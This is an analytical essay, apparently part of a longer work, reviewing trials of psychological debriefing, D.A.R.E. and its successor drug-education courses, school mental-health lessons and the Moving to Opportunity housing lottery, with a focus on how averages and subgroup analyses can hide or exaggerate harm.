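*Psychological Debriefing for Road Traffic Accident Victims* (Mayou, Ehlers and Hobbs, 2000) reports a three-year follow-up of a trial of 106 patients from an Oxford hospital. Half had been assigned to an hour of debriefing, mostly within two days of the accident. The researchers reached 61 of the 106 patients for the follow-up. The 30 debriefed patients had more psychiatric symptoms, pain, financial problems and trouble with everyday life than the 31 controls. Six of the debriefed patients described major chronic health problems, compared with one of the controls.

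The groups did not differ significantly in intrusive memories or avoidance, the symptoms debriefing was most directly supposed to prevent. But among the about 17 patients who had scored high on these symptoms in hospital, the controls had largely recovered after three years and the debriefed patients had not.

The debriefed patients had more pain and money trouble three years later, but an hour's conversation is unlikely to have caused either. They also had more severe limb injuries, which could explain both. Mayou and colleagues adjusted for injury severity, and the differences in pain and everyday functioning remained significant. However, a severity score given in hospital may be a poor guide to how well a limb will heal.

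In *Emotional or educational debriefing after psychological trauma*, Sijbrandij, Olff and colleagues (2006) tested the emotional and educational parts of debriefing separately. In Amsterdam, they randomly assigned 236 survivors of assaults and accidents to one of three groups. One group described the event and their emotions in detail but received no teaching about stress. Another received the teaching but skipped the stage about emotions, and the third had no debriefing. On a PTSD scale that runs to 68, average scores fell over six months from 20 to about 10 in both debriefed groups and from 18 to 10 in the control group. The differences between the groups were not significant.

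Fifty-nine participants had at least two symptoms of hyperarousal at the start, such as poor sleep or being easily startled. Among them, those who had the emotional session had more PTSD symptoms than the controls six weeks later, but not six months later. Only about 5 percent of all participants had PTSD at the first follow-up, so the trial could easily have missed a small benefit or harm.

### The trials combined

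Rose and colleagues' review, for Cochrane, covers trials of a single session within a month of the event. They found 15, most of them of poor quality, and could combine the results of nine. They measured differences in PTSD severity in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely people's scores vary. Debriefed people scored 0.11 standard deviations worse than controls at one to four months, 0.26 worse at six to thirteen months and 0.17 worse at three years. Only the difference at six to thirteen months is significant, and its interval begins at 0.01. (The abstract prints the interval for the earliest period as 0.10 to 0.32. It has presumably lost a minus sign, since 0.11 should be near the middle.)

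The evidence of harm is therefore fairly weak, particularly since the debriefing group was more badly injured in both the burn and road accident trials. Bisson points out that two other trials, with better-matched groups, found no real difference. The evidence against a useful benefit is much stronger. In the first four months, the upper end of the interval is an improvement of about a tenth of a standard deviation, which few patients would notice. Rose and colleagues concluded that compulsory debriefing should stop, and this follows even if the session is harmless, because people should not be forced to relive a trauma without a useful benefit.

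### Ratings and symptoms side by side

Neither Mayou's team nor Sijbrandij's reported whether patients found the session helpful. Bisson did ask his burn patients, and his thesis describes several other studies that measured both satisfaction and symptoms.

| People debriefed | Random assignment? | Opinion of the session | Later symptoms, compared with people not debriefed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burn patients in Wales | Yes | 52% of those who answered found it "definitely useful" | Worse at 13 months, after a worse start |
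| Women who had miscarried | Yes | 74 out of 100 for helpfulness, on average | No significant difference at 4 months |
| Firefighters after a hotel fire in Norway | No | 38 of 39 found it useful | No significant difference at about 2 weeks |
| Emergency and disaster workers after an Australian earthquake | No | 80% found it helpful | No better over 2 years |
| Soldiers who buried the dead in the Gulf War | No | 50% found it helpful | No significant difference at 9 months |

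The 52 percent figure overstates the burn patients' enthusiasm, because it represents 16 people, while 57 debriefed patients completed the study. Those who found the session useful did no better than the rest. Even if they had, this would not have shown that the debriefing worked, since people who are recovering well may remember their whole hospital stay more favorably.

### Why people can value a session that does not help

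Most people recover from a frightening event without treatment. In one small study, 65 percent of assault victims had the symptoms of PTSD after a week and 15 percent after three months, though many participants dropped out.

Another trial that Bisson describes, of 157 victims of violent crime, shows how misleading this recovery can be. Among those who had a debriefing and some education about trauma, the average score on a scale of intrusive memories and avoidance fell from 28.5 at the start to 15.9 eleven months later. Among those who had only filled in the researchers' questionnaires, it fell almost as much, from 28.0 to 15.9. A woman in the debriefed group could truthfully say that she had been in a bad way, had talked it through with someone, and now felt much better. But she could not know how much she would have recovered without the debriefing, just as the Cambridge-Somerville men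 could not know how they would have fared without their counsellors.

The same is true of someone who recovers more slowly because of a debriefing. If a road accident patient still has nightmares three years later, she will naturally blame the accident.

People also value kindness whether or not it reduces their symptoms. In the miscarriage trial, 71 percent of the debriefed women felt they had been given a chance to talk about their feelings, compared with 29 percent of the others. Someone had listened to the debriefed women for an hour, and they could reasonably call that helpful even if it made no difference to their distress four months later.

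Debriefing may also make its own failure harder to notice. The debriefer tells people that bad dreams and jumpiness are normal, so someone who still has them weeks later may see no reason to doubt the treatment. Some clinicians have argued that an increase in symptoms after debriefing is a natural part of adjustment. Bisson knew of no evidence for this, and anyone who accepts the argument can count both improvement and deterioration as signs that the session worked.

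### How talking could slow recovery

If debriefing does harm some people, the most likely cause is the detailed retelling. Sijbrandij and colleagues suggest that describing the event while highly aroused may disturb how the brain stores the memory and may also leave people feeling less in control. They then stay in a state of alarm, and their symptoms get worse instead of fading.

Like debriefing, exposure therapy, an established treatment for PTSD, has people confront the memory, but it does so repeatedly, giving the fear time to subside. A debriefing stirs up the fear once and ends within an hour or so. The psychologist Rachman warned in 1980 that very brief exposure to disturbing material could hinder recovery, although Bisson cites his work on emotional processing as part of the case for debriefing.

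A rival explanation is that teaching people about stress makes them notice symptoms they would otherwise have ignored. The Amsterdam trial counts somewhat against this, because the teaching alone did no detectable harm, while the emotional session seemed to harm the most agitated people. But that finding comes from 59 people in three groups. With three kinds of symptom, two kinds of debriefing and three follow-up dates, the researchers had up to 18 chances to find a difference. If those were independent, chance would produce at least one result as strong as theirs about 9% of the time.

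The evidence on timing also fits the theory poorly. If arousal is the problem, the earliest sessions should do the most harm, but the Effective Health Care Alliance Programme's *Does brief psychological debriefing help manage psychological distress after trauma* (2006) reports a trial of 77 people in which those counselled within 10 hours did much better than those counselled after more than 48. The burn trial found weak correlations in the other direction, with slightly fewer symptoms in patients debriefed later, although Bisson writes that they did worse. Neither comparison can show whether an early session is better than none.

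### Group sessions for rescue crews

Mitchell and his colleague Everly argue that debriefing should be used only as part of a larger stress management program. Dyregrov considers the group essential. A firefighter debriefed in a group hears his colleagues describe the same fears, while a burn patient debriefed alone has only the debriefer's word that his reactions are normal. Mayou and colleagues accept that their one-hour sessions with individual patients differed a good deal from the original models, which were for rescue workers and took at least two or three hours.

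This is a fair objection to using the patient trials as evidence about ambulance crews, but it does not justify debriefing patients. Mitchell also seems to have narrowed his claims over time. According to Bisson, Mitchell's 1983 article presented debriefing as suitable for individuals as well as groups.

The firefighters, disaster workers and soldiers in the table are closer to the people Mitchell had in mind, and debriefing did not visibly help them either. Other studies of emergency workers had conflicting results. After a mass shooting in Texas, those who attended a debriefing reported less depression and anxiety a month later. Police officers debriefed after a plane crash in Amsterdam did about as well as their colleagues at eight months, but had more symptoms of hyperarousal at eighteen. None of these studies assigned people to debriefing at random. After the Australian earthquake, for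 instance, the debriefed workers were more likely to be counsellors and coordinators, and to have worked away from danger.

*A randomised controlled trial of group debriefing* tested debriefing on 64 students who had watched a distressing video of paramedics treating the victims of a road accident. Half were randomly assigned to a group debriefing, and the other half had tea and biscuits and chatted among themselves. A month later, the groups did not differ significantly in distress or trauma symptoms, but the debriefed students were more likely to recall having wanted to talk to someone about the video. Watching a video is very different from pulling bodies out of a car, so the trial provides little evidence about debriefing for rescue crews.

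### What professional bodies advise

The Society of Clinical Psychology's *Psychological Debriefing for Post-Traumatic Stress Disorder* rates the method "No Research Support/Treatment is Potentially Harmful". Rose and colleagues suggest the "screen and treat" approach from a 2005 British guideline, in which services check who still has symptoms and treat those people.

Victims can still get help under this advice. Mayou and colleagues recommend immediate support and practical help, followed by a later check for lasting problems. For people who already have severe symptoms in the first weeks, Sijbrandij and colleagues recommend four or five sessions of cognitive behavioural therapy. In an earlier trial with such patients, five sessions of this therapy prevented PTSD, but five sessions of supportive counselling did not, so the benefit probably did not come just from having someone to talk to.

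### When satisfaction is the right outcome

Satisfaction ratings measure how people experienced a service. Patients are the best judges of whether a nurse listened to them or whether a session came when they were in too much pain to concentrate. Low ratings are also a useful warning, since people tend to leave a program they dislike, or resent it if they have to stay.

Satisfaction is the right outcome to measure when the purpose of a service is the experience itself. A hospital that wants women to feel heard after a miscarriage should ask them whether they do. It still needs a control group, because some women will feel heard without a special session. In the miscarriage trial, 71 percent of the debriefed women felt heard, compared with 29 percent of the controls, so the session accounted for 42 percentage points. The debriefed women were also less likely to have looked for more information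 about their miscarriage (29 percent, compared with 78 percent of the controls), perhaps because the session had answered their questions.

The hospital could reasonably offer the session on those grounds, without claiming that it prevents PTSD. But it would still have to measure the women's symptoms to find out whether the session was making any of them worse. The miscarriage trial, with about 20 women in each group, was too small to rule out such harm.

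## Testing lessons taught to every pupil: D.A.R.E. and its successors

A course taught to every pupil mostly reaches children who do not have the problem it is meant to prevent, whereas debriefing is given to people who have been through something frightening. A small harm to each of those children can therefore add up to more than a large benefit to the few who do have the problem.

Suppose a school teaches 1,000 twelve-year-olds about alcohol, and 50 of them already drink. The course persuades 10 of the 50 to stop, an impressive result. But it also makes alcohol seem more interesting to the other 950, and 19 of them (2 in 100) start drinking as a result. Overall, the course leaves the school with nine more drinkers.

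Small harms are hard to detect. Evaluators would need about 3,800 pupils in each group to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a rise in drinking from 10 to 12 percent, and more if they assigned whole schools instead of individual pupils.

### Seventeen lessons from a police officer

The Los Angeles police and the city's school district created D.A.R.E. in 1983. A uniformed officer visited the classroom once a week for 17 weeks, usually in the last year of elementary school. *Assessing the Effects of School-Based Drug Education* (Rosenbaum and Hanson, 1998) traces the course partly to the idea of psychological inoculation. Children practised refusing drugs in role plays to prepare them to refuse a real offer, much as a vaccine uses a weak dose of an infection to prepare the body for a real one. Other lessons covered self-esteem, advertising, gangs and breathing exercises for stress, and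 the course ended with an award assembly.

By 1996, D.A.R.E. was in about 70 percent of American school districts and 44 other countries, and reportedly reached 25 million pupils. If it had harmed 1 percent of them, it would have harmed 250,000 children.

Many early evaluations were favourable, but some of them surveyed pupils only after the course and had no control group. Rosenbaum and Hanson noticed that better-designed studies found less effect on drug use.

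### Little or no effect on drug use

Ennett, Tobler and colleagues (1994), in *A Meta-Analysis of Project DARE Outcome Evaluations*, reviewed eight of the more rigorous studies. The effects on drug use shortly after the course ranged from 0.00 to 0.11 standard deviations. Even the largest effect was small. It would reduce the share of pupils using a drug from, for example, 20 percent to roughly 17 percent.

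Later reviews found little or no effect. *The Role of Law Enforcement Officers/Police in Drug Prevention within Educational Settings* lists a 2004 meta-analysis by West and O'Neal among the studies that found no effect. Pan and Bai combined 20 studies in *A Multivariate Approach to a Meta-Analytic Review of the Effectiveness* (2009) and found an overall effect below the conventional threshold for a small effect.

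Few children of 11 or 12 use drugs, so short studies could have missed a reduction in later drug use. In Rosenbaum and Hanson's sample, the share of pupils who had used marijuana in the past month rose from 2.5 percent to more than 25 percent over four years, as most of them went through high school.

But longer studies did not find a benefit either. In *Project DARE* (1999), Lynam, Milich and colleagues followed up 1,002 people at age 20 who had taken either D.A.R.E. or a standard drug-education course in sixth grade. The groups differed little in drug use, attitudes to drugs or self-esteem, and the D.A.R.E. group did not do better on any measure. An earlier five-year study, *The effectiveness of Drug Abuse Resistance Education (project DARE)* (1996), also compared D.A.R.E. with other drug education, so neither study can show whether D.A.R.E. is better or worse than no lessons.

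Rosenbaum and Hanson followed 1,798 Illinois pupils for more than six years. They matched 36 elementary schools in pairs, and in the 12 urban and suburban pairs they randomly chose which school would get D.A.R.E. In the six rural pairs, they had to give the program to schools where officers were already available. D.A.R.E. had no significant overall effect on any of the four main measures: recent and lifetime use of alcohol, and recent and lifetime use of all drugs combined.

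The earlier reports from this study show that a single follow-up can mislead. After four years, D.A.R.E. pupils reported first getting drunk at a later age than the controls did. After five years, this difference had disappeared, and the D.A.R.E. pupils reported significantly more drug and alcohol use. When the researchers analysed all the years together, neither the benefit nor the harm remained.

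### The suburban boomerang

Suburban pupils who had taken D.A.R.E. scored significantly higher than suburban controls on all four measures of drug use, by an average of 3 to 5 percentage points. They also reported more delinquency. Urban and rural pupils showed no significant change in drug use.

The four significant results are weaker evidence than they seem. The measures overlap heavily, since a pupil who drank last month counts in all of them. The researchers also looked for different effects among girls, black pupils and Hispanic pupils, and in the three kinds of area, which made it more likely that a subgroup effect would appear by chance.

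Another problem is that only about 640 of the pupils were suburban, and they came from a handful of schools. The researchers tested for resemblance between pupils at the same school, found correlations mostly well below 0.05, and concluded that they could leave the schools out of their main model. But with about 50 pupils per school, even a correlation of 0.02 would roughly halve the information in the sample. A result that just reached the 5 percent level in that model would then occur by chance about 16 times in a hundred.

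Rosenbaum and Hanson also repeated the analysis, adjusting for the other drug education that pupils received in later years. Three of the four suburban differences were then no longer significant, leaving only the one in lifetime use of all drugs. But the adjusted analyses generally covered fewer pupils, about 1,250 instead of 1,770, which makes any effect harder to detect. The loss of significance is therefore weaker evidence against the finding than it would be in the full sample.

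The best reason to take the boomerang effect seriously is that Rosenbaum and Hanson said they had found it again in a separate study of different pupils, though they had not yet published that study. They had no firm explanation for the effect. Observers noticed that officers in urban schools spent more time with pupils outside the classroom, while those in suburban schools tended to leave quickly. The researchers speculated that suburban children were less impressed by the officers, or more fascinated by the drugs and paraphernalia the officers described.

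The suburban result justifies another trial, but it is not enough to conclude that D.A.R.E. increased drug use in suburbs generally. CEBCP's *Individuals*, an entry in an online catalogue of policing research, classifies the whole study as showing no evidence of an effect.

The same study also found that the more additional drug education pupils had after sixth grade, the more drugs they used. This association is more dramatic but probably deserves even less trust, because nobody assigned those lessons at random, and schools with a growing drug problem may have taught more of them.

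### Take Charge of Your Life

Facing mounting criticism, D.A.R.E. announced in February 2001 that it would overhaul its program and concentrate on grades 7 and 9 (Sack, 2001, *DARE Anti-Drug Program To Shift Strategy*). The Robert Wood Johnson Foundation, a large health charity, paid for a new course and a trial of it.

The course was called Take Charge of Your Life. Officers taught ten lessons in seventh grade and seven more in ninth. The lessons included more discussion than the original program, and officers gave pupils survey figures to counter the belief that everybody takes drugs.

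The first results were promising. Education Week (2002) reported that pupils in the new course scored 6 percent higher than controls on decision-making and 5 percent higher on their ability to refuse drugs.

The final results were worse. *The Adolescent Substance Abuse Prevention Study*, by Sloboda, Stephens and colleagues, randomly assigned 83 groups of schools in six metropolitan areas and analysed surveys from 17,320 pupils. By eleventh grade, pupils assigned to the course reported more drinking and smoking than the controls. According to CrimeSolutions' *Taking Charge of Your Life*, they also reported more drunkenness and binge drinking. Marijuana use did not differ significantly.

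The harm occurred among pupils who were not using the substances when the trial began, and mostly among white pupils. Pupils who already used marijuana seem to have benefited. The Inter-American Development Bank's *Taking Charge of Your Life* puts the reduction in their use at 9.8 percent. The example of the 1,000 twelve-year-olds has the same pattern. Sloboda and colleagues concluded that schools should not give the course to every pupil.

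This is much better evidence of harm than the suburban boomerang effect. The trial was nearly ten times as large as Rosenbaum and Hanson's, and its analysis accounted for similarities between pupils at the same school. The increases in drinking and smoking appeared in the whole sample, although the finding that they were concentrated among non-users depends on subgroup analysis.

However, CSPV (2010), a position summary on the program, reports no difference between the groups in use of any substance over the past 12 months. The extra drinking and smoking appeared only in answers to questions about the past month or fortnight. The course may have led pupils who would have drunk anyway to drink more often, rather than creating new drinkers. Some of the short-term difference may also have been due to chance.

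The groups also differed in size, with 10,028 pupils in the course and 7,292 controls, although nearly equal numbers of school groups had been assigned to each. Parents had to give active consent, so different kinds of families could have agreed in the two groups. This is less worrying because the pupils' backgrounds and drug use were similar at the start.

Some of the control schools were still teaching the old D.A.R.E. course, according to Education Week, so the trial compared the new course with a mixture of the old one and no D.A.R.E. This would make little difference to the results if the old course had no effect.

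### keepin' it REAL

D.A.R.E. then adopted keepin' it REAL, a course that other researchers had developed. REAL stands for refuse, explain, avoid and leave, four ways of turning down drugs. ADAW, an addiction newsletter, reports that the middle-school version began in 2010 and the elementary version in 2012–2013.

The course had done fairly well in a large trial in Phoenix, but the pupils were mostly Mexican American middle schoolers, and their teachers were not police officers. When its developers tested it on fifth graders, it did not reduce their drug use. Two critics, Caputi and McLellan, complained that nobody had shown it worked when D.A.R.E. officers taught it.

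Hansen, Beamon and colleagues (2023) evaluated the elementary course in *D.A.R.E./keepin’ it REAL elementary curriculum*, under a contract with D.A.R.E. America. They surveyed 6,122 fifth graders before officers taught the course. Among the pupils they could still survey a year later, 1.8 percent of those who had taken the course had drunk alcohol in the past month, compared with 9.7 percent of the controls.

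However, the researchers simulated the control group because they thought it would be too hard to find schools for a real one. They used a formula to predict what each pupil would have done without the course, based on the pupil's age and attitudes and on how attitudes had changed with age in 25 earlier studies. Over the year, the share of real pupils who drank rose only from 1.65 to 1.77 percent. Almost all of the apparent benefit comes from the predicted rise among the simulated controls, from 2.4 to 9.7 percent.

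That prediction looks much too steep. The weights that Hansen and colleagues published imply that a typical pupil's odds of drinking rise more than fourfold with each year of age, even if his attitudes stay the same. They estimated those weights from surveys taken before the course, in which no more than about a hundred pupils had drunk in the past month. They also compared older and younger children within a single grade. The oldest fifth graders include children who have repeated a year, so they may be a poor guide to how their younger classmates will behave a year later.

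The pandemic weakens the comparison further, because most schools taught the course online in the second year and children stuck at home may have had fewer chances to drink. Three quarters of the pupils had also dropped out of the study by the one-year follow-up. Hansen and colleagues acknowledge this loss and the very low rates of drinking, but still conclude that the course was having a positive effect. Their data don't support that conclusion, though they don't suggest harm either.

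A randomized trial in Brazil is more informative. The police-taught program there, PROERD, reaches about 40 percent of schools and uses a version of keepin' it REAL. According to *Implementation fidelity of a Brazilian drug use prevention program*, it did not prevent drug use in fifth or seventh grade. The seventh-grade course seemed to make pupils more likely to accept marijuana and to intend to smoke, and the fifth-grade course slightly reduced pupils' decision-making skills. These were secondary outcomes, so some could be false positives. Brazilian schools may also differ from American ones, but D.A.R.E. has no comparable trial of its own.

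### What D.A.R.E. and its supporters reply

D.A.R.E. has acknowledged that its original course failed to change behaviour. Its head, Frank Pegueros, told ADAW that the organization had looked for a new program because research showed "that we did not have positive behavioral outcomes for elementary school".

Supporters of the original course argued that its effects faded because pupils needed more lessons later on. This was reasonable, since many of the early gains in attitudes did fade. Take Charge of Your Life, which had lessons in both seventh and ninth grade, tested this idea and had worse results.

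D.A.R.E. also points to its officers' training. Officers take an 80-hour course on teaching the lessons exactly as written, while teachers usually get a day or two of training for a prevention program. In the 2023 study, classroom teachers judged that officers had met about 95 percent of the lessons' objectives. But teaching lessons as written only helps if the lessons work, and D.A.R.E.-trained officers also taught Take Charge of Your Life.

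Another defence is that the lessons improve relations between children and the police, which could be a good reason to keep an officer in the classroom even if the course has no effect on drug use. Rosenbaum and Hanson found that D.A.R.E. pupils had better attitudes to the police immediately after the course, but the difference had gone a year later, and the full analysis found no lasting effect. A school could still value a temporary improvement, but it would be hard to justify 17 lessons on drugs for that purpose when an officer could get to know the children in other ways, such as coaching football.

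D.A.R.E. now reaches about 1.2 million American pupils, according to Hansen and colleagues. That is far fewer than the 25 million claimed for 1996, though the two figures may be based on different ways of counting pupils.

### Lessons about mental health

Many schools now teach whole classes how to manage their emotions. Like D.A.R.E., these lessons are supposed to give children skills before they need them.

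The MYRIAD trial, published in 2022, tested mindfulness lessons, which teach pupils to pay calm attention to their thoughts and feelings. Researchers randomly assigned about 85 British schools, with more than 8,000 pupils, to teach mindfulness or continue their usual social and emotional lessons. A year later, the pupils taught mindfulness were doing no better than the others on risk of depression, behaviour or well-being.

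A 2023 study of an Australian course called WISE Teens had more worrying results. Of just over a thousand young teenagers, some learned skills from dialectical behaviour therapy, a treatment for people who have great difficulty controlling their emotions, and the rest had ordinary classes. Just after the course, the pupils who had taken it reported more symptoms of depression and anxiety than the others. Most of the differences had faded six months later, but those who took the course still reported worse relationships with their parents.

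The psychologist Lucy Foulkes and the psychiatrist Argyris Stringaris have argued that school mental health programs can do harm and that researchers should routinely check for it. The lessons may encourage pupils to dwell on unhappy thoughts without giving them enough help to deal with them. This explanation is plausible and resembles one proposed for the harm from debriefing. But a mostly temporary rise in reported symptoms might also mean that pupils had become better at noticing or describing feelings they already had, although that less easily explains their worse relationships with parents.

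Offering help only to pupils who already have symptoms would spare the rest this risk, but it would miss children whose distress nobody has noticed and might embarrass those it singled out. The Cambridge-Somerville staff recruited "average" boys for much the same reason. A trial could compare the two approaches by assigning some schools to teach everyone, others to screen pupils and help those who need it, and a third group to carry on as usual.

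## Looking for harm in subgroups: Moving to Opportunity

Sloboda and colleagues learned which pupils Take Charge of Your Life had harmed only because they analysed those who already used drugs separately from those who did not. An average across all participants can hide such harm, as in the example of the after-school club that halved truancy among girls and raised it among boys.

A larger trial would not solve this problem. Suppose a city holds a lottery among 800 families, each with one teenager, and gives housing vouchers to half of them. Each half has 200 girls and 200 boys. A few years later, the half without vouchers has 20 depressed girls and 20 depressed boys, and the half with vouchers has 10 depressed girls and 30 depressed boys. Both halves have 40 depressed teenagers, so the average effect is zero, and adding families would only measure that average more precisely. A trial of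 an AI adviser could hide harm to some users in the same way.

Something similar seems to have happened in a real housing lottery called Moving to Opportunity.

### The lottery and its three groups

Between 1994 and 1998, the US Department of Housing and Urban Development randomly assigned 4,604 families in Baltimore, Boston, Chicago, Los Angeles and New York. All the families had children and lived in public housing in very poor areas. Most were Black or Hispanic families headed by single mothers. They had volunteered, and most said they wanted to get away from drugs and gangs.

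One group received a voucher that subsidized the rent on a private home, but for the first year they could use it only in areas where fewer than 10 percent of people were poor. They also had help finding a home. Another group received an ordinary voucher they could use anywhere. The control group received no new help but could stay in public housing.

*Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects* (Kling, Liebman and Katz, 2007) reports on the families in 2002, four to seven years after the lottery. Only 47 percent of the families offered the low-poverty voucher had used it to move, compared with 60 percent of those offered the ordinary one. Some control families had moved too. The average poverty rate where families had lived since the lottery was 33 percent in the low-poverty voucher group, 35 percent in the ordinary voucher group and 45 percent in the control group, so the trial compared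 poor areas with somewhat poorer ones.

### Adults' work and health

The vouchers had no detectable effect on adults' earnings, employment or use of welfare. The share of adults with earnings rose from under 25 percent in early 1995 to over 50 percent in 2001, but it rose about equally in all three groups.

The low-poverty voucher did seem to improve adults' mental health. About 47 percent of the controls said they felt calm and peaceful, and the offer of a voucher raised that share by 6 percentage points. The offer also lowered the obesity rate by 5 points, although adults' physical health overall did not clearly improve.

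### Girls gained and boys lost

Kling and colleagues combined 15 measures of physical and mental health, risky behaviour and education into an index for young people aged 15 to 20, with higher scores meaning better outcomes. The low-poverty voucher barely changed the average score, raising it by 0.02 standard deviations. But it raised girls' scores by 0.14 and lowered boys' scores by 0.10. The ordinary voucher similarly raised girls' scores by 0.11 and lowered boys' scores by 0.08.

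The offer of a low-poverty voucher halved the share of girls who had used marijuana in the past month, which was 13 percent in the control group. Among boys, it raised the share who smoked from about 13 percent to 23 percent, and the share who had serious injuries outside sport from 6 percent to 15 percent.

These increases among boys are probably exaggerated. Fewer than half of the families used the low-poverty voucher. If the offer did not affect the rest, the boys who moved must account for the whole increase in injuries, and moving must have raised their injury rate by about 22 percentage points. Subtracting 22 points from their actual rate gives a rate without the move of zero or less, but a group of teenage boys in poor areas would surely have had some injuries. The same calculation for smoking also gives zero or less.

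The effects on boys were mixed. In *Neighborhood Effects on Crime for Female and Male Youth*, Kling, Ludwig and Katz found that the offer of a move reduced boys' arrests for violent crime, at least at first, but increased their arrests for property crime. Girls had fewer arrests for both.

### Mental disorders ten years later

From 2008 to 2010, researchers interviewed a younger set of children, who were eight or younger at the time of the lottery and were now 13 to 19. Kessler, Duncan and colleagues (2014), in *Associations of Housing Mobility Interventions for Children in High-Poverty Neighborhoods*, reported how many had a mental disorder in the year before the interview. The table gives the results for depression, PTSD and conduct disorder (a persistent pattern of aggression, theft or serious rule-breaking).

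| Disorder | Low-poverty voucher | Ordinary voucher | Control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depression, boys | 7.1% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Depression, girls | 6.5% | 6.5% | 10.9% |
| Depression, both sexes | 6.8% | 6.1% | 7.1% |
| PTSD, boys | 6.2% | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| PTSD, girls | 8.2% | 4.5% | 6.7% |
| Conduct disorder, boys | 6.4% | 4.2% | 2.1% |
| Conduct disorder, girls | 1.5% | 0.3% | 2.9% |

The figures for depression closely resemble those in the invented lottery. The low-poverty voucher made almost no difference for boys and girls combined, but depression was twice as common among boys with the voucher as among boys without it.

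The medical journal JAMA retracted this article in 2016 and replaced it with a corrected version. In *Notice of Retraction and Replacement*, Kessler, Duncan and Gennetian (2016) and their co-authors explained that they had not updated some figures from an earlier analysis. The percentages in the table did not change, but the P value for the fall in girls' depression with the ordinary voucher was .06, not .04. The result was therefore not significant at the 5 percent level, and they removed it from their conclusions. The correction did not affect the results for boys.

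The difference between .04 and .06 is slight, so girls may well have become less depressed. Still, the original claim should not be cited. In July 2026 it remained in the abstract of the copy of Kessler and colleagues' article on a co-author's website.

The PTSD figures have a different problem, because the interviewers used a shortened questionnaire that could not produce a diagnosis directly. The researchers used a formula, based on a national survey of mostly older people, to estimate each teenager's probability of having PTSD, then drew a yes or no at random with that probability. In *Early-childhood housing mobility and subsequent PTSD in adolescence* (2016), Norris, Wilson and colleagues point out that under this formula, a teenager who reported a bad beating by a parent was less likely to get a diagnosis. They also found that 456 of the 1,863 boys had no interview at all, so the researchers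 had to fill in their results from little more than their family background.

Norris and colleagues reran the analysis hundreds of times with different random draws and slightly different formulas, and the harm to boys usually remained significant. Boys in the voucher groups do seem to have answered the questions about trauma and distress differently. It is much less certain that a clinician would have diagnosed three times as many of them with PTSD.

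### Children who moved young

In *The Effects of Exposure to Better Neighborhoods on Children*, Chetty, Hendren and Katz (2016) used tax records to see how the children had done as adults. Children who moved to a lower-poverty area before they were 13 were more likely to go to college, earned more and were less likely to become single parents. Those who moved as teenagers did slightly worse than they would have without the move.

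The earlier follow-ups could not have found the gain in earnings, because the youngest children were still at school. Averaging all the children together might also have hidden much of it, since losses among those who moved as teenagers would have offset some of the younger children's gains.

Higher earnings for young movers in general are compatible with the finding that boys had more mental disorders. But they make it harder to describe the vouchers as simply good or bad for boys, because a boy could have a more troubled adolescence and a better-paid job later.

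### Why boys might have done worse

Kling and Liebman (2004), in *Experimental Analysis of Neighborhood Effects on Youth*, found that families with boys and families with girls had moved to similar neighbourhoods. Boys and girls therefore seem to have responded differently to much the same surroundings.

Chetty and colleagues suggest that disruption may explain the losses among teenagers. A 15-year-old who changes neighbourhoods may lose his friends and have to start at a new school, with only a few years left to benefit from the better area. This is plausible, but it cannot easily explain the mental disorders among boys who were eight or younger at the time of the lottery, many of them toddlers with few friendships to lose. Most families also did not go far, with only 16 percent of the low-poverty voucher group moving 10 miles or more.

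Later moves could still have disrupted the younger boys' friendships. In a 2026 preprint, *Indirect effect, through aspects of neighborhood affluence and racial/ethnic composition*, Krasnova, Duncan and colleagues estimate that vouchers led to about 0.6 extra moves per child over the whole study. The increase was the same for girls, who did not do worse, so disruption could explain the difference only if boys cope less well with moving. When they added the number of moves to their model of how the vouchers affected mental health, the results hardly changed.

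They also discuss the friends boys made afterwards. Earlier studies found that boys in voucher families were more likely to have friends who used drugs, which might explain some of the smoking and property crime. But boys already getting into trouble may seek out such friends, so the friendships could be a result of the problem rather than its cause.

Boys may also have faced more discrimination or felt poorer beside better-off neighbours. Researchers did not measure class discrimination and asked only some of the children about racial discrimination. Few families moved to mostly white areas, and on average 82 percent of residents in the low-poverty voucher group's neighbourhoods belonged to ethnic minorities. This makes a large effect of racial discrimination less likely, though a few boys could have suffered badly from it.

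Krasnova and colleagues estimate that the vouchers raised the share of boys with mood disorders, which include depression, by 1 percentage point. The interval runs from a 2-point decrease to a 4-point increase, so it is unclear whether the vouchers caused any increase. The researchers estimate that changes in neighbourhood wealth and ethnic mix account for most of the 1-point rise.

Kling and colleagues found that girls gained more and boys lost more in the cities where vouchers had reduced neighbourhood poverty more. This suggests that the new neighbourhood mattered more than the upheaval of moving. But the evidence is weak, because the comparison has only 15 data points, three groups in each of five cities.

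The girls' gains are a little easier to explain. They may have had less sexual harassment to fear in safer areas, and perhaps made new friends more easily. Neither explains why the chance to move would harm boys.

### When to believe a subgroup effect

Every subgroup tested adds another chance of a false positive, so a subgroup effect is more credible if the researchers named the subgroup in advance, tested whether the effect differed between subgroups, corrected for the number of tests, and found the effect again in other people.

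Before looking at the data, Kling and colleagues decided to analyze girls and boys separately. They expected boys to benefit more, partly because early results from the same experiment suggested it. The result surprised them, which doesn't invalidate the test, but most of the explanations came afterward. Chetty and colleagues had a reason from outside the experiment to examine age, because a companion study of other families suggested that each extra year of childhood in a better area helps. D.A.R.E.'s suburban pupils, by contrast, were one of several subgroups the researchers checked.

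Testing the difference matters because people often conclude that two groups differ when only one has a significant result. Suppose a program reduces truancy by 10 percentage points among girls, with an interval from 1 to 19, and by 6 points among boys, with an interval from 3 points more truancy to 15 points less. Reporting that the program works only for girls would be wrong, because the 4-point difference could easily be due to chance. People can also wrongly conclude that two groups don't differ because neither has a significant result. In the invented housing lottery, neither the girls' gain nor the boys' loss is statistically significant alone, but chance would produce a difference this large between the two effects only about 2% of the time.

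In Moving to Opportunity, the low-poverty voucher's effects on girls and boys differed by 0.235 standard deviations on the index. Chance would produce a difference that large less than one time in a million. Kessler and colleagues also tested whether the voucher's effects on six disorders differed by sex. The difference was significant for depression, PTSD and conduct disorder, even after they corrected for multiple tests.

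The number of tests is a bigger problem for the claim that boys were harmed. Kling and colleagues made 120 separate estimates, and 17 were significant, while chance alone would produce about six. Of the 30 estimates for boys, four showed significant harm and one showed a significant benefit, less anxiety with the ordinary voucher. A simple correction for the number of tests divides the usual 5 percent threshold by 120, which gives about 0.04 percent. On the overall index, the girls' gain from the low-poverty voucher and the difference between the sexes both meet this threshold, but the boys' loss, with a p-value of about 0.14 percent, does not. The threshold is too strict for an index that already combines many outcomes. But Kling and Liebman, who used a more careful correction, also concluded that the girls' gains were among the results least likely to be due to chance.

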